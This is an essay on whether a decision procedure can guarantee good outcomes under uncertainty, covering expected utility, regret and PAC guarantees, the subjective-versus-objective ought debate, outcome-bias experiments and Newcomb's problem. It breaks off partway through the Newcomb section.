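# Whether an Agent's Decision Procedure Can Guarantee Good Outcomes Under Uncertainty

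## Decisions, outcomes and what a guarantee could mean

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure what will result. An agent is anything that chooses acts based on information and goals, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Its decision procedure is the rule that selects an act given what the agent knows and wants. The outcome depends on both the act and facts the agent may not know, so a procedure can select the right act every time while the agent still does badly. Decision analysts consider this elementary. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote Ward Edwards from 1984: "A good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome." It is much harder to say what a decision procedure can guarantee, and people who accept Edwards's statement disagree considerably about this.

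### A choice in a table

Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains the basic ideas using the example of a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. In the table below, the rows are acts and the columns are states, which are full descriptions of the facts that matter to the choice and that the sailor does not control. Exactly one state holds. Each cell stands for the outcome of that act in that state, and its number is a utility, a measure of how much the sailor wants that outcome. The heater row is an addition to Thoma's example.

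| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Live on the boat with no heater | 180 | 10 | 95 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding state: EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(A, S), summing over the states S. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, living on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. This is higher than the expected utility of staying at home, so under orthodox decision theory, the agent should live on the boat. If the probability that the boat is seaworthy falls below 4/9, the agent should stay at home instead.

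This sum makes sense only if the utilities represent more than a ranking of the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how preferences over lotteries provide the extra information. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between going to Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

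Some comparisons between acts do not require probabilities. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. For example, living on a boat with a heater dominates living on it without one. This reasoning assumes that the act does not affect which state holds. A smoker cannot justify smoking by arguing that he would enjoy it however long he lived, because smoking affects how long he is likely to live. If one act dominated all the others, an agent that chose it could be sure that no other available act would have turned out better, although the outcome might still be very bad.

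Most choices offer no such act. Neither the boat nor the home town dominates the other. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson write that we are "condemned to live as gamblers." They describe a conservationist who can release a moth in the hope that it will eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. Releasing the moth is better if it eats the cactus and worse if it does not, because the effort is wasted.

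### Known odds, unknown odds and missing columns

Following Frank Knight's 1921 work, economists distinguish choices under risk, where the probabilities are given, as in roulette, from choices under uncertainty, where the agent has to supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge whether they apply to that mountain on that day.

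Sometimes the sailor's evidence will not support a single probability. A popular way to represent this is to use a set of probabilities instead. If she will say only that the chance of a seaworthy boat is between 30% and 70%, then the expected utility of living aboard is between 74 and 146. Staying at home is worth 100, which falls within that range, so she cannot choose by expected utility alone and needs a further rule, perhaps a cautious one.

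An agent can also be ignorant in a way that probabilities over the table's states cannot represent. Schipper (2014) defines unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". The conservationist's table has no column for the state in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. She left that state out because she had not thought of it, not because she judged it improbable. In Australia in the 1920s the real moth did destroy the cactus, but Steele and Stefánsson note that other imported pest controls there turned out worse. An agent that suspects a column is missing can set aside some probability for "something else", but it then has to guess how good or bad that would be.

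### Two reliable agents

Picture two agents, each reliable in its own way. The sound chooser always picks the act that is best given what it knows and wants. The sure winner always ends up with a good outcome. It is easy to run the two together, but neither description implies the other: a sure winner might choose absurdly and enjoy endless luck. (Intent alignment, the property of an AI system that is trying to do what its operator wants whether or not it succeeds, is closer kin to sound choosing than to sure winning.)

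Crossing the quality of the decision with the quality of the outcome gives four combinations, and all of them occur.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | A patient has a worthwhile operation and recovers | A patient has the same operation and dies of it |
| Bad decision | A driver goes a year without insurance and has no accident | A driver goes a year without insurance and crashes |

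The operation example comes from Baron and Hershey. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the higher figure applies to those who survive, surgery gives him an expected 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years of life, compared with 10 without it. Surgery therefore looks like a good decision, even though about one in twelve patients who choose it will die from it. The example of the uninsured driver, who "made a poor decision and got away with it", comes from the Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain*.

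Good decisions can often end badly. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of poker, where the correct play may have only a 51% chance of winning. Poker players use "resulting" as a disparaging term for judging a play by how the hand came out.

People still judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a list of medical decisions with their outcomes and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. A physician's decision to operate on a heart patient scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the students had the same facts and odds in both versions. The sample was small, but in six of seven such pairs, more students favored the successful case than the unsuccessful one, and the seventh was tied.

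Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant to judging a decision. An observer who does not know what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a sign of bad thinking, which is why space-shuttle accidents lead to inquiries. The students, however, did know what the decision maker knew, so they did not have this reason to judge the decision by its outcome.

### Two doors

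However clever an agent's decision procedure is, the agent's limited information is an obstacle to guaranteeing good outcomes. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes an agent that sees an observation but never the state itself, so its policy can depend only on the observation. If two states produce the same observation, the agent has to behave the same way in both.

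Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors and a disaster behind the other. The agent must open one door, and everything it can observe is the same whether the prize is on the left or the right. The probability p that it opens the left door is therefore the same in both cases. If the agent does not randomise, p is 0 or 1.

- If the prize is on the left, the agent fails with probability 1 − p.
- If the prize is on the right, it fails with probability p.

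The two failure probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one state the agent fails at least half the time.

The proof doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, motives or prior probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that the prize is on the left nine times in ten. If it always goes left, it wins 90% of the time overall but always fails when the prize is on the right. Choosing by a fair coin toss lowers the worst-case failure rate across the two locations to 50%, and no procedure can lower it further.

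The proof assumes that the agent must choose one of the two doors. If the agent can also walk away, it can be certain of avoiding the disaster, but only by giving up the prize. So the limit applies only where no single act is acceptable in both states.

Better information helps, up to a calculable limit. Suppose the agent has a signal that points to the prize 90% of the time, whichever door the prize is behind. An agent that follows it succeeds 90% of the time in each state. To see that no other use of the signal does better in both states, let a be the probability of opening the left door when the signal points left, and b the probability of opening the left door when it points right.

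- If the prize is on the left, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9a + 0.1b.
- If the prize is on the right, it succeeds with probability 0.1(1 − a) + 0.9(1 − b).

These two probabilities sum to 1 + 0.8(a − b), which is at most 1.8, so the smaller is at most 0.9. An agent can raise its chance of success in one state above 90% by following the signal less often, but only by lowering its chance in the other. With three independent signals of the same quality, an agent that goes with the majority would succeed 97.2% of the time in either state, but no finite number of such signals would raise this to 100%.

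The general form of this argument is Le Cam's two-point method, which statisticians still use. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) uses it to show that no estimator can be accurate in every case when two quite different truths generate nearly the same data. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) gives a bound that covers both versions of the doors. In the worse of two states, the error rate is at least ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of the evidence differs between the two states, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With no signal, TV is 0 and the bound is 0.5; with the 90% signal, TV is 0.8 and the bound is 0.1. The bound reaches zero only when TV is 1. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the same condition from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, showing that any test must sometimes err unless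 the two states have essentially no possible observations in common.

### Kinds of guarantee

In many problems, no decision procedure can make a good outcome certain, but weaker guarantees can be proved. A guarantee here is a proved statement about results, and it means little unless its strength and assumptions are stated. The list runs from strongest to weakest, though the order is rough towards the bottom, where a high guaranteed minimum may be worth more to an agent than a good expected outcome.

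| Guarantee | What the proof establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The outcome is good in every possible state | Whether the list of states is complete |
| High probability | The outcome is good with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ | How bad the remaining cases are |
| Average over many choices | The mean result over a long run is good | Any single choice, including one that ends the run |
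| Expectation | The probability-weighted value of the choice is high | The actual result, and whether the probabilities are right |
| Floor | In every state within a stated set, the result is no worse than a stated level | States outside the set, and whether the floor is high enough |
| Comparison | The result is close to what a stated policy would have got | Whether that policy does well |

High-probability guarantees limit how often a procedure fails, but Simeone stresses that they don't limit how badly. For example, a procedure that secures a utility of at least 50 in 99% of cases may deliver 49 in the remaining 1%, or a ruinous loss. Covering severity requires a separate measure, the average result among the failures.

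An expectation differs from an average over many choices, which describes results the agent actually gets. It applies to a single choice and weights the possible results by their probabilities, though most of those results never happen. The boat, for example, has an expected utility of 110, but no outcome in the sailor's table is worth 110.

Staying at home gives the sailor a floor of 100, the payoff in either state, while the boat's floor is only 20. A guarantee can also combine a floor with a probability. Simeone proves that if a set of states contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, then an agent that picks the act with the best worst case in that set will get at least that worst-case value with probability at least 1 − α. This can fail in a case like the conservationist's moth, because her set leaves out a state she never conceived of.

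Comparison guarantees are the main kind of guarantee in the theory of learning agents, and they are usually stated in terms of regret. Regret is the gap between what an agent got and what a stated comparison policy would have got. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the comparison is usually with the best available policy. The regret after T episodes is then R(T) = Σ (V* − Vₖ), where V* is the expected reward of the best policy, Vₖ is the expected reward of the policy the agent followed in episode k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to T.

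An agent's expected regret depends on the policy it is compared with, so the same results can give different values. If an agent guesses in 100 rounds of the two-door game, with a coin toss placing the prize each time and no signal, its expected regret is zero relative to a policy of always opening the left door. Relative to a policy that is given the prize's location each time, its expected regret is 50 prizes.

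Regret is also a total, so it doesn't show how the losses are spread across episodes. For most problems of interest, the best achievable bound grows like the square root of T, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. But when T is a million, its square root is 1,000, and if an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, a regret of 1,000 allows a thousand complete failures. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) points out that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could, over an endless run, give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) raises a similar objection about clinical trials, which cannot give patients a harmful drug for thousands of episodes while the algorithm learns.

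Steier's preferred alternative is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Under this guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent has a policy within ε of the best after a stated number of episodes. Dann and colleagues use a version that caps the number of episodes in which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than ε, but an agent can meet that cap and still fall short by half of ε in every episode, forever.

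Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite cap of this kind, for small enough ε, and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even on a slot machine with two levers of unknown payout. The reason is similar to the one for the two doors. An agent that gives up on the worse-looking lever after finitely many pulls might have seen the same results on a machine where that lever was the better one. On that machine, it would keep losing at a steady rate.

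Their own proposal, uniform-PAC, limits the number of mistakes of every size at once, and yields both PAC bounds and low regret with high probability, though not low regret in expectation. However, *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an algorithm that meets this standard can still follow a very bad policy at some very late time. This matters a great deal when no later action can recover the loss, though it hardly matters at a slot machine.

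## The view that a decision is judged by what the agent knew

An agent can't use facts it doesn't have. Many people who study decisions therefore think a decision should be judged by what the agent knew, which options it had and what it wanted, not by what happened next. On this view, Baron and Hershey's heart patient chose well if he opted for the bypass, even if he died on the operating table.

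### Decision analysts and rational agents

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, helped to build a profession on this idea. According to Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a participant in a General Electric seminar asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. He later coined the term "decision analysis" for methods of applying decision theory to such problems. In a 1966 paper, Howard defined a good decision as a logical one, based on the decision maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome as one that the decision maker values highly. He hoped that good decisions would produce as many good outcomes as possible, but his definition of a good decision did not require a good outcome.

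Howard also held that a probability describes someone's state of knowledge, not a frequency in the world. So two people can face the same choice, choose differently, and both decide well, even though only one of them will turn out to have picked the better act. If the sailor has read a worrying survey of the boat and puts its chance of being seaworthy at 30%, she should stay at home. Her brother, who hasn't read the survey and puts the chance at 50%, should go.

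Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish rationality from omniscience in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define a rational agent as one that picks the act it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge it started with. An omniscient agent would know how each act will actually turn out. In their example, a pedestrian sees a friend across the street and checks that there is no traffic. Crossing is then rational, even though a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills the pedestrian.

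This standard is less forgiving than it sounds. Russell and Norvig's pedestrian can't excuse himself for walking under a truck by pointing out that he never looked and so had no evidence of a truck. Looking first was one of his options, and it had a higher expected score than stepping out blind. (An agent is not at fault, on this standard, for a consequence that nobody could have conceived of.)

The main argument for the standard rests on the purpose of judging decisions, which is to give advice and to learn how to choose better. Baron and Hershey point out that information which arrives only after the choice plays no direct part in either, and that an outcome by itself cannot improve a decision unless the decision maker is clairvoyant. Nobody can follow the instruction "do whatever will turn out best" as it stands, but people can follow "do whatever has the highest expected utility", at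 least in simple cases.

### The drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard test case in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The table uses the utilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

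| | B cures, C kills | C cures, B kills | Expected utility at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Prescribe B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Prescribe C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Jill should prescribe A, and hardly anyone disputes this. If she prescribed B and John recovered, she would still deserve blame for prescribing it. The case is useful because Jill knows that A is not the best drug, since in every column another drug would do better.

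Choosing the act most likely to turn out best is therefore not a way to connect good decisions with good outcomes. B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best drug, and A has no chance, so a doctor who followed that rule would choose B or C and kill half of the patients in John's position.

Jill has to name a drug, and neither B nor C dominates A, since each beats A in only one column. One of them beats A in each column, but that doesn't mean "anything but A" dominates A, because "anything but A" isn't an act she can perform.

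If Jill thinks that B is the cure with probability p, then B's expected utility is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. That exceeds 90, the utility of the drug she knows to be second best, only when p is above 0.95. So she should stay with the second-best drug until she is more than 95% sure which of the others is the cure.

Jill can use the same numbers to calculate the value of finding out which drug cures. If a test could tell her for certain, she could expect 100 units of utility instead of 90, so the test is worth up to 10 units to her. If running the test would reduce her expected utility by more than that, perhaps because the delay would harm John, she should skip it. Decision analysts routinely make this calculation, and they use it to answer the worry that judging decisions by what the agent knew excuses ignorance, since Jill must still work out how much knowing the missing fact would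 be worth.

### The miners and their advisers

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case with the same structure that comes from a footnote in a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, the rescuers don't know which, and flood water is approaching. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten live; if they block the other one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water fills both shafts halfway and drowns only the lowest miner.

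If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five of them on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. The rescuers should block neither unless they are more than 90% sure which shaft the miners are in.

Kolodny and MacFarlane discuss a puzzle that this case raises. The rescuers could reasonably think, "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A," and, "If they are in B, we ought to block B." Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, but they ought not to block either. Kolodny and MacFarlane's drastic solution is to deny that modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from "if P then Q" and P, holds for every "if" sentence.

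Many moral philosophers would say instead that "ought" has two senses. An agent objectively ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, and subjectively ought to do whatever is best in light of its own information. The rescuers objectively ought to block the miners' shaft and subjectively ought to block neither, so the two claims don't contradict each other.

Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this fails to make sense of advice. Suppose a rescuer says, "I ought to leave both shafts open," and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block A." They seem to disagree, but they would not be disagreeing if each were using "ought" in a different sense.

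Adding more advisers worsens what Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts." Imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will behave. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and seal A, and anyone in B will drown. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way, the water will split evenly, and one miner will die wherever the miners are. This adviser says to block A, which guarantees nine survivors. Blocking A is the best act given what the adviser knows, but not given all the facts or what the rescuers knew, so it would make a third "ought".

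Having many "oughts" is probably a bigger problem for a theory of the word than for a theory of decisions. Anyone assessing a decision can state whose information they are using, and the right act changes as better information arrives. How to analyze the adviser's "No" is a good question, but the answer would not change what the rescuers should do before an adviser arrives.

### Objectivists

Some philosophers nevertheless hold that the right act is the one that is in fact best, whatever the agent knows. G. E. Moore defended this position in 1912. He considered the objection that nobody can know which act is best, and replied that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do something when it is very probably best, even if it turns out not to be.

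Kolodny and MacFarlane note that that reply can't help here, because the rescuers are certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best act. They think it also fails in ordinary cases. A driver comes to a blind intersection on a country road. Almost certainly no car is coming, so speeding through is almost certainly best in light of all the facts, but the driver still isn't justified in saying that she ought to do it.

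They quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that the objective "ought" only gives a ranking of the acts in each state, while a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better one act is than another. To see this in Jill's case, suppose the wrong drug only leaves John with a rash, at a utility of 85 instead of −100. The ranking in each state and the odds stay the same, but B now has an expected utility of 92.5, which beats A's 90, so Jill should gamble.

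Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* is a more recent defense of objectivism. In its main example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet, with no reason to suspect that the switch is wired to a bomb. The explosion kills twenty people. Many people feel that Chen did nothing wrong. Graham's objectivist answers that she acted wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who mistakenly takes another person's identical coat from a cloakroom. The objectivist even accepts that Chen would have deserved blame for leaving the switch alone, although that was the right act. So objectivists can agree with everyone else about whom to blame while disagreeing about which acts to call wrong.

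Graham also denies that objectivism is useless as a guide. Suppose a selfish person becomes convinced that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. That theory is objective, since how well off someone is doesn't depend on their evidence, but the selfish person can still use it under uncertainty by combining its evaluations of the possible outcomes with a reasonable decision theory. A conscientious person can do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong. If critics object that the decision theory then provides some of the guidance, Graham replies that every moral theory needs some added reasoning before anyone can apply it.

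The blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) reports Graham's view that an objectivist Jill, if she is a conscientious doctor, would prescribe A. She would knowingly commit a minor wrong because the alternatives risk a much graver one.

That is the right prescription, but it leaves little to argue about. An objectivist who weighs possible wrongs by how likely and how grave they are comes very close to maximizing expected utility, so a decision procedure built by a sensible objectivist would give John the same drug as one built by Howard. The same post suggests that each side may be stressing a different truth. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how well things go for John, which is objective and comes in degrees, but she decides what to do by considering which act has the best prospects of achieving that.

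### Zimmerman's middle position

Michael Zimmerman thinks that the dispute is real and that the objectivists are wrong. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (2007), he uses the example of someone who borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. In 1930 W. D. Ross held that the borrower's duty was to get the book there, so he would fail in it if the post lost the book, even if he had wrapped it carefully, and fulfil it if the book happened to arrive despite careless wrapping. By 1939 Ross had changed his mind and held that the borrower's duty was to do what he believed would best suit the situation, so he only had to aim at getting the book there.

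Zimmerman rejects both positions. Ross's later view makes any act right, however vile, as long as the agent believes it best suits the situation, and it leaves an agent in doubt with nothing to investigate. On Zimmerman's Prospective View, an agent ought to take the best bet given its evidence, so the borrower must do whatever is most likely to get the book to its owner by Friday. *Living with Uncertainty*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes a version of Jill's case that separates the three positions. Drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes B would be, and the available evidence favors C, so Zimmerman holds that she ought to give him C.

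The difference between belief and evidence matters when judging whether an agent is reliable. A doctor who is convinced, without evidence, that B is the cure, and who reasons flawlessly from there, will prescribe B. She would meet a standard based only on her beliefs. Howard refers to what the decision maker knows, and Russell and Norvig refer to what the agent has perceived, which both suggest a standard closer to Zimmerman's.

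Zimmerman's main argument against objectivism starts from the premise that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Jill would be conscientious in prescribing the safe drug even though she knows it isn't the best one, so prescribing it can't be wrong. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, shows that this premise is weak. Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may *risk* doing wrong. Suppose Jill thinks it 99.998% likely that objectivism is true, and therefore that prescribing the safe drug is wrong. She should obviously still prescribe it. It is hard to see why 0.002% of doubt should make the difference between a permissible risk and an impermissible act.

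The case for the safe drug doesn't need this premise, though, because it depends on the stakes and the odds. Zimmerman's own figures are 50 for a cure, 40 for partial relief and −100 for death, which give the safe drug an expected value of 40 and each of the others −25.

There is also a reason for an agent not to make right choices its goal. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* points out that if Jill wanted above all to avoid acting wrongly, she would have a reason to make herself incompetent, because morality requires very little of people who can't do much. Likewise, an agent whose goal was to choose well given what it knows could stay ignorant and keep a perfect record. A sound chooser avoids this because its goal is John's recovery. It uses the standard to pick acts, and would welcome more information.

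### Outcome bias in the laboratory

People often fail to apply this standard even when they accept it. In the first of five experiments by Baron and Hershey, all with the same design, 20 students rated a physician's decision more highly when the heart patient survived.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Average advantage for good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, rated −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
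| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, rated −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97, by type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Cash gambles, rated −30 to 30 | 9.91 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, rated −30 to 30 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble for them | Measured by changes of mind |

The later experiments addressed possible justifications for the students' ratings. Students might have suspected that a real doctor would know more than the description mentioned, so the third experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. The effect was still there. Students even rated someone who had turned down a gamble about 5 points higher when the gamble would have lost. Students might also have blamed how the surgeon performed the operation rather than the decision, so in the fourth experiment the physician who made the decision never performed the procedure. In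 that experiment, Baron and Hershey counted quality ratings only from students who said that outcomes should not matter.

In the fifth experiment, each student saw only one outcome. Another student chose between two decks of cards, twice, and a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". Among students who saw two wins, 18 became more willing to let the other student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who saw two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 didn't change. In half of the cases, the loser had chosen better than the winner. She sensibly switched to the ordinary deck after losing with the mystery deck, whereas the winner switched away from the mystery deck even though her win was a reason to stay with it.

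These samples were small. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. In standard deviations (Cohen's d), these gaps are 1.10 and 0.77, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The 1988 figures were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two studies are hard to compare because the original students rated both versions, and some remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

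The replication also made it harder to call the effect a "bias". Most of the 2023 participants said that they should take the outcome into account, and the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. In contrast, seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked after their first experiment said that they should not have done so. Only 44 of the 2023 participants said that outcomes should not count. They still showed the effect, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, though the group is too small to estimate the gap very precisely.

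So most of the 2023 participants may have been applying a standard that decision analysts reject, rather than failing to follow their own. They may also have been defending the rating they had just given, since the question came after it. Some may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes, which any good decision has to consider. And since nobody rated the decision without knowing how it ended, the results don't show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

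### What a failure is evidence of

How much should a failure count against a decider when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew?

Suppose good deciders succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 50%, and a newcomer is equally likely to be either. Of 100 good deciders and 100 bad ones, 20 good and 50 bad will fail at their first attempt, so someone who fails has a 20/70, or about 29%, probability of being a good decider. Success is weaker evidence. 80 good and 50 bad deciders will succeed, so a success raises the probability only to about 62%. After two successes and one failure, the probability is about 51%, almost the same as the initial 50%.

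A judge can learn more from one result when the success rates of the correct and poor choices are further apart. If the correct play in poker wins 51% of the time and a poor one 49%, a single loss lowers the probability that the player chose correctly from 50% to 49%. A judge would need nearly 7,000 hands to tell the two plays apart from results alone, with a 5% chance of error either way.

In Baron and Hershey's heart case, the operation kills 8% of patients whether the physician recommended it after careful thought or on a whim, so a patient's death doesn't help distinguish a careful physician from a careless one.

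Outcomes can also provide evidence about the odds. In some versions of the heart case, one study found a death rate of 12% and another found 4%, with no reason to trust either more. A physician who gives the two equal weight should estimate the risk at 8%. If the patient dies, the 12% figure becomes three times as probable as the 4% figure, and the estimate for the next patient rises to 10%. The new estimate may change the physician's next decision, but it doesn't make the previous one worse.

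Baron and Hershey also accept that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and serious harm is a clue to negligence. Judging by results is hard to avoid when decision makers have a motive to lie about what they knew.

On this view, an outcome is only evidence of a decision's quality. Other theorists think results should count directly, and they cite puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, in which agents who choose in the orthodox way predictably end up poorer.

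### When agents can't tell what their evidence supports

Much of the appeal of judging decisions by the agent's information is that agents seem able to follow this standard, though they may not always be able to. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that there is almost nothing about our own condition that we are always in a position to know. His example is a person who feels cold at dawn and warms up too gradually to notice until noon. The argument also applies to what evidence we have.

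Suppose Jill reads thousands of case reports, each of which makes it very slightly more probable that B is the cure. Together they raise the probability on her evidence from 50% to 99%. The right prescription changes from A to B at 95%. Now assume that whenever the probability is below 95%, she can know that it is.

1. Before the first report, her evidence is below the line, so she can know that it is.
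2. One report makes too small a difference for her to notice. If her evidence had crossed the line with the next report, she would have been just as confident that it hadn't, and wrong. Williamson holds that knowledge needs a margin for error, so if she knows that she is below the line now, she must still be below it after one more report.
3. Repeating that step takes her through every report, and her evidence is still below the line at the end.

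But at the end her evidence stands at 99%. If knowledge really requires a margin for error, we have to reject the assumption and accept that at some point A is the right choice but Jill can't know that it is. Amia Srinivasan, who has defended Williamson's argument, concludes that we should stop looking for norms where people can always tell whether they are obeying them.

Smith has a less delicate example. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or give one of two treatments. Any of the three options might cure it. Doing nothing might cost the patient the use of a foot, while either treatment might cost the use of a hand, which is much worse. Harry can't estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value, but Harry can't find out which option does. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would still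 do nothing, to avoid risking a hand. If so, Harry knowingly chooses an act that the Prospective View rules out, and seems right to do so, just as Jill did under the Objective View.

Zimmerman first replied that Harry ought to do whatever is prospectively best, whether or not he knows what that is, an answer Zimmerman called "admittedly unhelpful." Zimmerman changed the theory in a later book, as *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Under the revised theory, only the justified degrees of belief that the agent has actually formed count. Harry hasn't formed any about these outcomes, so he may fall back on caution.

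The change has serious drawbacks. If Harry thinks for another minute and works out the probabilities, we would normally say that he has discovered what he ought to do, but the revised theory implies that his obligation changed while he was thinking. The reviewer also asks about someone who borrows a book and forgets about it. If he has no beliefs that make returning it his best bet, then on the revised theory he may have no obligation to return it.

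It seems better to keep the standard and admit that agents can't always tell whether they have met it. Rival standards don't avoid this problem. Jill is even less likely to know whether she has chosen the drug that is in fact best. Weakening the standard until everyone could always tell whether they had met it would leave something like "do what seems best to you at the moment", and *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* warns that such an "ought" is close to trivial.

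A standard also does not have to serve as a set of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits R. Eugene Bales with distinguishing, in 1971, between a decision procedure and a criterion of right, which determines which acts are right. An agent can follow a rough procedure and still come close to the criterion. In the drug case, if Jill's evidence supports B at 94.9% and she mistakes this for a little over 95%, she prescribes a drug with an expected utility of 89.8 instead of 90. The kind of opacity that Williamson describes barely reduces her expected utility, because it arises where the two choices have nearly equal expected utilities.

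Larger misreadings are more serious. If Jill's evidence supports B at only 50% and she takes it to support B at 96%, she loses 90 units of expected utility, and she may feel just as confident as a doctor who has read the evidence correctly. She can guard against moderate errors by adding a margin, for example by prescribing B only when the evidence seems to put it at 98% or more. If she was in fact reading the evidence correctly, she loses at most 6 units by being this cautious. The margin would not help a doctor who reads 50% support as 98%.

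## The view that a decision procedure is judged by its results

Baron and Hershey's students rated a physician lower because of bad luck. But luck doesn't explain the losses when a procedure's users do badly again and again for reasons that anyone could have worked out before choosing. So someone can agree that we should judge a decision by what the agent knew, and still think that a procedure is bad if it predictably leaves its users worse off by their own standards.

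Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for this view by imagining people who hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, for fear that the loved ones will adopt the "correct" theory and do worse in life. Yudkowsky and Soares want a procedure that foreseeably serves the people who use it. They don't expect clairvoyance, so this isn't a return to the objective "ought".

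### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice, and she put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take only box B. The agent knows all this and also knows that the choice cannot change what is in the box.

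| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty | Average with a 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

People who take only box B ("one-boxers") find the million 99% of the time, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers always get the $1,000 but find the million only when the predictor is wrong, so they average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. One-boxers average more than two-boxers as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

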